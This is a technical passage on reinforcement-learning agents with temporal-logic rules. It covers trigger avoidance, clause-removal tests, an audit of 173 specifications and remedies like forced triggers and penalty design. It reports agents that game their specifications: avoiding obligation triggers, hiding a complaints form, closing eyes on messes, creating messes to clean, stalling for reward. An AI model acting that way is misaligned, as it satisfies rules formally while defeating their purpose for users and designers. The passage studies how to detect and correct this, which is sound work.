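A trigger rate shows what an agent does, but not whether a particular clause caused that behavior. A FrozenLake agent may take a detour because of the reset rule, or because it happened to find that route first.

To test the rule's influence, an engineer could replace reset with true. The response F true always holds, so the rule no longer requires anything, and the task becomes:

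F goal ∧ G ¬hole

The engineer would then train one group of agents on the original formula and another on the weakened one, and compare their behaviour. This is similar to *mutation testing*, in which software engineers make a small change to a program and check whether their tests detect it.

Bacchiani proves a theorem that limits what this comparison can show. Call the original formula "strong" and the weakened one "weak", so that every trace that satisfies the strong formula also satisfies the weak one. Suppose that some policy satisfies the strong formula with certainty. The proof has three steps:

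1. Every episode under this policy satisfies the strong formula, so it also satisfies the weak one. The policy's satisfaction probability is therefore 1 for both.
2. The average acceptance reward is proportional to the satisfaction probability, which cannot exceed 1. The policy is therefore optimal under both objectives.
3. Bacchiani's shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so the policy is also optimal under both objectives with shaping.

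In FrozenLake, the path through act and reset and the path around act are optimal for both formulas. Bacchiani concludes that a difference between the two groups may reflect only how the learner broke ties between equally good policies.

The theorem weakens the test most when the two groups behave alike, because the engineer can't then conclude that the clause was irrelevant to the task. Both groups may have settled on a policy that is optimal under both formulas. A difference between groups is more informative than Bacchiani's conclusion implies. If 50 agents trained on one formula reliably differ from 50 trained on the other, and the training was otherwise the same, then changing the formula caused the difference, even if only by influencing how the learner broke ties. Bacchiani's main FrozenLake result is of this kind, since acceptance reward and shaping have the same optimal policies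 but led to different amounts of avoidance. However, such a difference doesn't show that the clause made the learned behaviour necessary, and it could disappear under another learning rate or exploration schedule.

The theorem requires a policy that never fails, but a similar problem arises when the best policy is nearly perfect. A policy that satisfies the strong formula in 99% of episodes also satisfies the weak one in at least 99%, so it is within one percentage point of the best possible result on the weak formula. A learner may have trouble finding anything better.

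Avoiding the trigger can produce a tie between the weak and strong formulas even if every policy often fails. Suppose the best policy for the weak formula never meets the trigger. The missing clause doesn't affect that policy's episodes, so the policy scores the same on both formulas. No policy scores higher on the strong formula than on the weak one, so this policy is the best for both.

### When weakening changes the best policy

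The test works better if the two formulas have different optimal policies. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. The left route avoids the trigger but passes close to a hole, so it succeeds 95% of the time. The right route always reaches the goal safely and always meets the trigger, but the required response works only 90% of the time.

| Route | Success on the full formula | Success without the response rule |
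|---|---|---|
| Left, avoids the trigger | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right, meets the trigger | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A fully trained agent goes left under the full formula and right under the weakened one, a change that tie-breaking can't explain.

With an exact model, the engineer can check before training whether the full and weakened formulas share an optimal policy. The first step is to find the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy the full formula. The second is to find the highest probability of satisfying the weakened formula among the policies that achieve that maximum. If this equals the highest probability that any policy can achieve on the weakened formula, the two formulas share an optimal policy. Both steps are linear programmes of the kind used for the environmental floor, provided that the combined state tracks both formulas.

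Native reward can also break ties. Shah and colleagues trained agents on a weighted sum of native reward and reward from the formula. When the formula's weight was 100, the agents never completed the task and earned a native reward of 62.7. When the weight was 300, they completed the task 2.0 times per episode on average, and their native reward fell to 37.2. The formula as a whole influenced these agents, but the experiment does not separate the effects of its clauses.

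The closest published example of removing a single clause comes from Brozovich and colleagues, although they did not intend it as a test of the clause's influence. In one of their formulas, a four-legged robot must keep returning to a blue and a purple landmark, avoid a red one and avoid colliding with another robot. If it enters an orange landmark, it must later enter a yellow one. Another formula omits only this last rule. The average reward was 0.091 with the rule and 0.108 without it.

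The robot earned a reward each time it completed the formula, so the lower figure could mean that it entered orange and then had to visit yellow, that it took a longer route to avoid orange, or that the longer formula was harder to learn. The robot's inputs may have differed too, because they included some landmark positions only when those landmarks appeared in the formula. Recording how often each group entered orange would help distinguish these explanations. If the robots entered it often without the rule and rarely with it, they probably learned to avoid orange because of the rule.

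### The audit of 173 specifications

Some weakened formulas can be ruled out for this test without considering optimal policies. To find out how common they are, Bacchiani analysed 173 published specifications, 149 from *DeepLTL* and 24 from work on reward machines. These specifications contain 4,526 replaceable parts. A program checked how each replacement would change the formula and flagged several kinds of problem.

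The program flagged parts most often for a *collision* (3,482 parts, or 77%), where changing either of two parts produces the same formula. In G (act → F reset), replacing act with false removes the rule, and so does replacing reset with true. Retraining could show the effect of removing the whole rule, but not whether the trigger or the response was responsible.

It flagged another 1,297 parts (29%) as *root-necessary*, although many of these also had collisions. In F a ∧ F b, for example, a is root-necessary because no trace can succeed if a is replaced with false. The part goal in the FrozenLake formula is also root-necessary.

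The program also checked for formulas that simplify to a constant. If the whole task is F a, replacing a with true produces a formula that every trace satisfies, so every policy is optimal and the agent has nothing to learn.

Of the parts tested, 631 (14%) passed every check. The other 3,895 failed at least one, and since the collision and root-necessary flags add up to 4,779, at least 884 parts must have both. For example, a in F a ∧ F b is root-necessary and also collides with the larger part F a, because replacing either one with true leaves F b. By contrast, a would pass these checks in F (a ∧ F b) ∨ F c, where ∨ means "or". Replacing a with true gives a formula that no other replacement produces, and if a is replaced with false, the agent can still succeed by reaching c.

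None of the parts in the *DeepLTL* files survived, so all 631 surviving parts appear to come from the 24 reward-machine tasks. The overall survival rate of 14% therefore depends heavily on the mix of sources and would be a poor guide to the rate in other collections.

The collision rate also makes the problem look worse than it is. Each specification has about 26 parts, which suggests that the program counted nested parts such as b and F b separately. Replacing either with true has the same effect, so they collide almost automatically. An engineer could test colliding parts as a group. For the reset rule, this means testing whether the whole rule influenced training, which is usually what the engineer wants to know.

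In Bacchiani's own test worlds, the screen rejected every default weakening, either for a collision or because the weakened formula was equivalent to the original in that environment. Bacchiani says the theorem predicts this, but collisions depend on how a formula is written and the theorem is about which policies are optimal, so a formula can have either problem without the other.

Bacchiani trained no agents on the 173 specifications, so the audit can't show how often agents avoid triggers or satisfy these formulas vacuously. It also can't show that the 631 surviving parts are suitable for a retraining experiment. For example, if a map had no reachable act square, removing the reset rule would change nothing, and only an analysis of the environment would reveal this. The theorem may rule out further candidates wherever a perfect policy exists. The audit is a warning about a test that engineers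 might want to run, and it does not undermine the results of the papers that supplied the formulas.

### Two objectives that no policy can share

Bacchiani trained agents on two incompatible FrozenLake objectives to check that a valid comparison can detect the influence of training. One objective required the player to visit act, and the other required it never to visit act. Each was fully achievable on its own, and both had the same native return. The theorem does not apply because no policy can satisfy both objectives with certainty.

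Bacchiani trained 50 agents on each of the two objectives with acceptance reward, and all 100 learned to satisfy their own objective. Bacchiani then compared how often the two groups visited each state, using the *squared maximum mean discrepancy*. This measure adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups, so it is close to 0 if the groups are alike. The result was 0.618, while differences between random seeds alone would rarely produce a value above 0.026 (p = 0.0005).

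The two groups were certain to differ, because every successful agent in one group visited act and none in the other did. The experiment confirms that the method can detect a large difference, but it doesn't show how small an influence the method could detect, or whether the reset rule influenced the agents trained on the original formula.

A test of the reset rule needs objectives that differ in the response. Simply reversing the response is not enough. "Whenever act occurs, reset must follow" and "whenever act occurs, reset must never follow" sound incompatible, but a player that avoids act satisfies both. The engineer therefore has to require the trigger as well:

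F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ F act ∧ G (act → F reset)

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ F act ∧ G (act → G ¬reset)

No trace satisfies both formulas. If the map allows a perfect policy for each formula, and these policies earn equal native return, the engineer can train a group of agents on each formula and compare what they do after `act`. A difference would show that the response rule can shape behaviour when the agent has to meet the trigger. An agent trained on the original formula doesn't have to meet it, so it may have learned nothing from the rule about how to respond.

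## Deciding whether avoidance is a fault, and what to change

An agent that never meets a trigger may never have learned the response. Whether the engineer should do anything about this depends on what the rule is for. Compare two rules:

- Whenever there is a fire, put it out.
- Whenever a customer complains, answer.

Preventing every fire is the best way for a maintenance robot to satisfy the first rule. A customer-service agent that takes down the complaints form satisfies the second, but the customers still have their problems. Both agents have a trigger rate of 0 and a conditional vacuity score of 1. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes the faulty kind of avoidance as following the formal rules of a norm while circumventing its purpose. A temporal-logic formula doesn't state its purpose, so the engineer needs information from outside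 the formula to decide whether avoidance is a fault.

### Telling harmful avoidance from harmless avoidance

Whether avoidance is a fault depends largely on whether the trigger is itself harmful. Fires are harmful, so fewer fires are better even if the robot is bad at putting them out. Suppose a building has ten fires a year. A robot that prevents none of them but extinguishes 95% leaves 0.5 fires a year burning, while one that cuts fires to one every ten years leaves only 0.1, even if it can't extinguish any. But a complaint reports a harm that has already happened, and an agent can reduce complaints without reducing the harm.

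*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives an early example of this problem, in which an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes might close its eyes instead of cleaning. The harm comes from the messes themselves, which are still there when the robot can't see them. An engineer can detect this by measuring the messes with a camera that the robot doesn't control.

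It also matters who controls the trigger, since an agent can avoid only what it can influence. Alcaraz considers the related case in which an agent creates an exception to a norm, and holds the agent responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. But responsibility alone does not make the behaviour a fault. In one of Alcaraz's examples, an agent may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has drawn less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. Drawing less just to qualify counts as avoidance, but drawing less to share with the neighbours does not, because the agent had no other way to help them. The agent draws less in both cases, so the engineer can distinguish them only by listing the agent's legitimate goals.

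Avoidance can also keep an agent from doing its task. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. If the risk of a collision is zero in the garage and slightly higher on the road, the car will stay in the garage and ignore its user.

Finally, the trigger may occur in deployment whatever the agent does. Even a robot that avoids starting fires will sometimes face one that someone else started. It therefore needs a tested response, even though its avoidance is not a fault.

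| Rule | Is the trigger harmful? | Does avoidance hurt the task? | Can others cause the trigger? | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a fire starts, put it out | Yes | No | Yes | Keep the prevention and test the response |
| After a complaint, answer it | No, it reports a harm | Yes, customers get no help | Yes | Stop the avoidance |
| Near a person, slow down | No | Yes, if the cart takes long detours | Yes | Train and test the response |
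| After entering the maintenance area, visit R | Depends on what the area represents | No | Only if someone redirects the cab | Find out what the area represents |

Because of these distinctions, not all of Bacchiani's advice for policies that perform equally well suits every rule. Tests that force the trigger are useful for all four. But Bacchiani also recommends choosing the policy that exercises the clause, or retraining towards it. For the fire rule, that would mean choosing the robot that lets fires start.

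### Testing from states where the trigger has occurred

No published study appears to have applied a remedy to an agent that avoids triggering an obligation and then measured how its trigger rate and compliance changed. The closest evidence comes from agents trained or tested under conditional rules.

The simplest response is to leave the agent as it is and test it in the situation it has avoided. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes such a test for a backup duty, which applies only when an agent has failed its main duty. In its example, the agent should reach a checkpoint, but if it slips north towards a playground, it should return to the start and try again. The test forces the agent north and checks from there whether the duty to return holds.

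This kind of test doesn't teach the agent anything, and its result depends on the starting states, as did the earlier estimates from forced triggers. If the engineer then trains the agent on the states where it failed, those states no longer provide an independent test, so the engineer should keep some of them out of training.

### Letting the environment impose the trigger during training

Suppose an agent can avoid the trigger when it has a choice, but the simulator forces the trigger in 20% of training episodes. Under an acceptance reward, an agent that can't respond succeeds in at most 80% of episodes, while one that responds correctly 90% of the time can succeed in 98%. Learning the response now raises the agent's expected reward, and the forced episodes give it regular practice.

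In the other 80% of episodes, the agent will still avoid the trigger, because causing it would lower its success rate there from 100% to 90%. This suits the fire rule, where the engineer wants both prevention and a working response, but imposing the trigger wouldn't stop the customer-service agent from taking down the complaints form. Imposing it too often can also distort the rest of the agent's behaviour. If fires are far more common in training than in the real building, the robot may learn to wait beside the extinguisher instead of doing its other work.

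Neufeld and colleagues trained agents to play the arcade game Pac-Man under a rule that the player must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The player moves through a maze, earns 10 points for each food pellet, and can eat ghosts for a short time after eating a special pellet. The obligation begins when the game does, so the player can't avoid triggering it. The agents received a penalty for breaking the rule. Agents trained with PPO, a common training algorithm for neural networks, broke the rule in 6% of games, compared with 73% for agents trained without it. With DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, agents broke it in 12% of games, compared with 65%. In both cases, the agents won almost as many games as those trained without the rule.

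The agents could still avoid the deadline. When a second rule forbade eating ghosts, the DQN agents broke the first rule in 41% of games and ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game. In at least half of their games, they therefore did neither, which is possible only if the score never reached 100. These agents won 18% of their games. The published averages don't show whether they had learned to keep their scores low or just lost early. PPO agents trained on the same two rules ate about one ghost per game and won 82%.

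### Requiring the trigger as part of the task

The engineer can rule out avoidance by adding F act to the FrozenLake formula, as in the pair of objectives suggested earlier for testing the reset rule. The task then fails if the agent goes around act. In Bacchiani's control experiment, every agent that had to visit act learned to do so, but that objective did not require a response.

Another Pac-Man experiment by Neufeld and colleagues provides some evidence about the effect of requiring agents to trigger a rule they might otherwise avoid. It kept the two conflicting rules, to eat a ghost before 100 points and not to eat ghosts, and added a third rule that the player must stop for one turn after eating a ghost. The first rule therefore required agents to trigger the third. The PPO agents ate 1.10 ghosts per game and failed to stop after about 0.3% of them, while agents trained without any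 of the rules failed to stop after 93%. PPO agents trained only on the ban ate a ghost about once in 200 games, so they would have had little chance to practise stopping. Neufeld and colleagues did not train agents on the stopping rule without the requirement to eat a ghost, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that requirement.

This remedy is suitable only for triggers that the agent should be allowed to cause. Adding F fire to the fire rule would make starting a fire part of the robot's task. Also, a single occurrence of act satisfies F act, so the agent can choose the easiest one, such as an act square next to reset. If the response works only 90% of the time, no policy can satisfy the amended task more often than that.

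The vacuity check also stops being useful for reset. Replacing reset with false now gives a formula that contains both F act and G ¬act, which no trace can satisfy. Every policy that ever succeeds therefore gets a vacuity score of 0, and the engineer has to rely on the measure of compliance when triggered.

### Rewarding compliance only when triggered

A reward for complying at every step has an unwanted effect, because a conditional rule also holds while its trigger is absent. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, illustrate this with a merchant who collects ore and wood to sell at a market. The rule is "when at a tree, do not take wood", and the merchant earns an extra reward r at every step on which it isn't breaking the rule. They compare three policies:

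- Obey the rule and take only ore to the market.
- Break the rule and take both ore and wood.
- Stay in an area full of bandits until the game ends, which gives five more steps of reward than going to the market.

With a typical discount factor of 0.9, which reduces a reward's value by a tenth for each step of delay, obeying beats breaking the rule only if r is above 103. Going to the market beats staying with the bandits only if r is below 60, so no value of r makes obedience the best policy. In experiments, the trained agents got stuck in cycles to collect more reward.

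Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore replaced the reward for compliance with a penalty for each violation. The agent no longer gets a reward for stalling, but it can still avoid every penalty by never meeting the trigger. If the response sometimes fails, avoidance remains the better choice.

Rewarding the agent each time it discharges an obligation creates the opposite problem. Amodei and colleagues warned that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might create work for itself. Suppose a robot has 100 steps and gets a reward of 1 for each mess it cleans. Three messes are already on the floor, cleaning one takes four steps, and making a new one takes one step. Cleaning only the existing messes takes 12 steps and yields a reward of 3. If the robot uses the remaining 88 steps to make and clean new messes, it can clean 17 more, for a total reward of 20. Compliance is 100% in both cases,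 so only the trigger rate shows the difference.

The engineer could try to balance payments and penalties. If the agent responds successfully with probability c, earns d for a success and loses f for a failure, the average value of a trigger is:

c·d − (1 − c)·f

The agent gains by causing triggers if the value of a trigger is positive, and by avoiding them if it is negative. With c = 0.9 and d = 1, a penalty of 9 makes the value zero. If practice raises c to 0.95, each trigger is worth 0.5, so the agent has a reason to cause more. If c falls to 0.85, each trigger is worth −0.5, so the agent has a reason to avoid them. A fixed payment and penalty therefore can't keep the agent neutral while its skill is changing.

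A cap on the total reward would limit how many messes are worth making, but Amodei and colleagues note that it wouldn't stop the robot from closing its eyes. A better solution is to reward only responses to triggers that the agent didn't cause. In a simulator, the engineer can impose the triggers and reward only responses to those. Elsewhere, the engineer needs a way to decide whether the agent caused each trigger, such as Alcaraz's test of responsibility. None of these experiments tested this kind of reward.

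Setting penalties also takes trial and error, and the agent must be retrained whenever the norms change, according to AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025). For Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues automated the search for penalties, with 100 trials for each set of rules. When the rules conflicted, too high a penalty for eating ghosts could make the agents more likely to break the rule that required them to eat one.

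### Rewriting the specification

Sometimes the specification uses the wrong trigger. A rule that applies "whenever the robot sees a mess" gives the robot a reason not to look. Changing the trigger to "whenever there is a mess", as recorded by a separate camera, removes that reason. The engineer can also forbid a particular kind of avoidance. For example, adding G form_open to the complaints rule would require the form to stay available.

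Changes like these can create new loopholes. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising an agent for having too much influence over its surroundings, and warn that the agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

Alcaraz's methods change the order of priorities instead. The simplest one first minimises violations, then minimises the use of exceptions the agent created itself, and only then maximises reward. It stopped the tram from making itself late so that it could speed. But the test worlds were deterministic, and in a random environment a strict order of priorities can keep the car in the garage. Alcaraz suggests allowing some tolerance at each level. In Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues found that relaxing the order greatly improved compliance with a lower-priority rule and only slightly worsened compliance with the higher-priority one.

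Software can also rewrite specifications automatically. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2026), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program for tasks that consist of reaching regions while staying within safe areas. If an agent completes part of a task less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec tries four changes in turn:

1. Narrow the target region or the safe area.
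2. Add a waypoint.
3. Restrict the starting region to states from which the agent tends to succeed.
4. Add an alternative route through regions already in the specification.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trace satisfying the new specification also satisfies the original. In one test, the target region included a blocked room from which the agent couldn't escape. Excluding that room raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In a world of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised success from almost zero to about 60% with one learning algorithm. With another algorithm, it couldn't help because the agent produced no successful episodes to learn from on the difficult parts of the task.

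AutoSpec addresses specifications that are too coarse for an agent to learn from, which is a different problem from avoidance. Its task language cannot directly express "whenever A, B must follow". It also acts only when the success rate is low, so it would not change an agent that succeeds by avoiding a trigger.

One of AutoSpec's changes could make avoidance permanent. In one test, the agent often failed in a narrow passage, so AutoSpec stopped treating the area around those failures as safe. The agent learned a longer route, and its success rate rose from 30% to 75%. If an agent often failed after meeting a trigger, a similar program might forbid the trigger instead of helping the agent learn the response.

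A program to correct avoidance would have to monitor the trigger rate as well as the success rate. If the trigger rate was too low, the program could add F act to the formula as a conjunct, so that every trace satisfying the new formula would also satisfy the old one. An engineer would still have to specify which triggers the agent may cause, because the program could otherwise add F fire, which requires a fire to occur.
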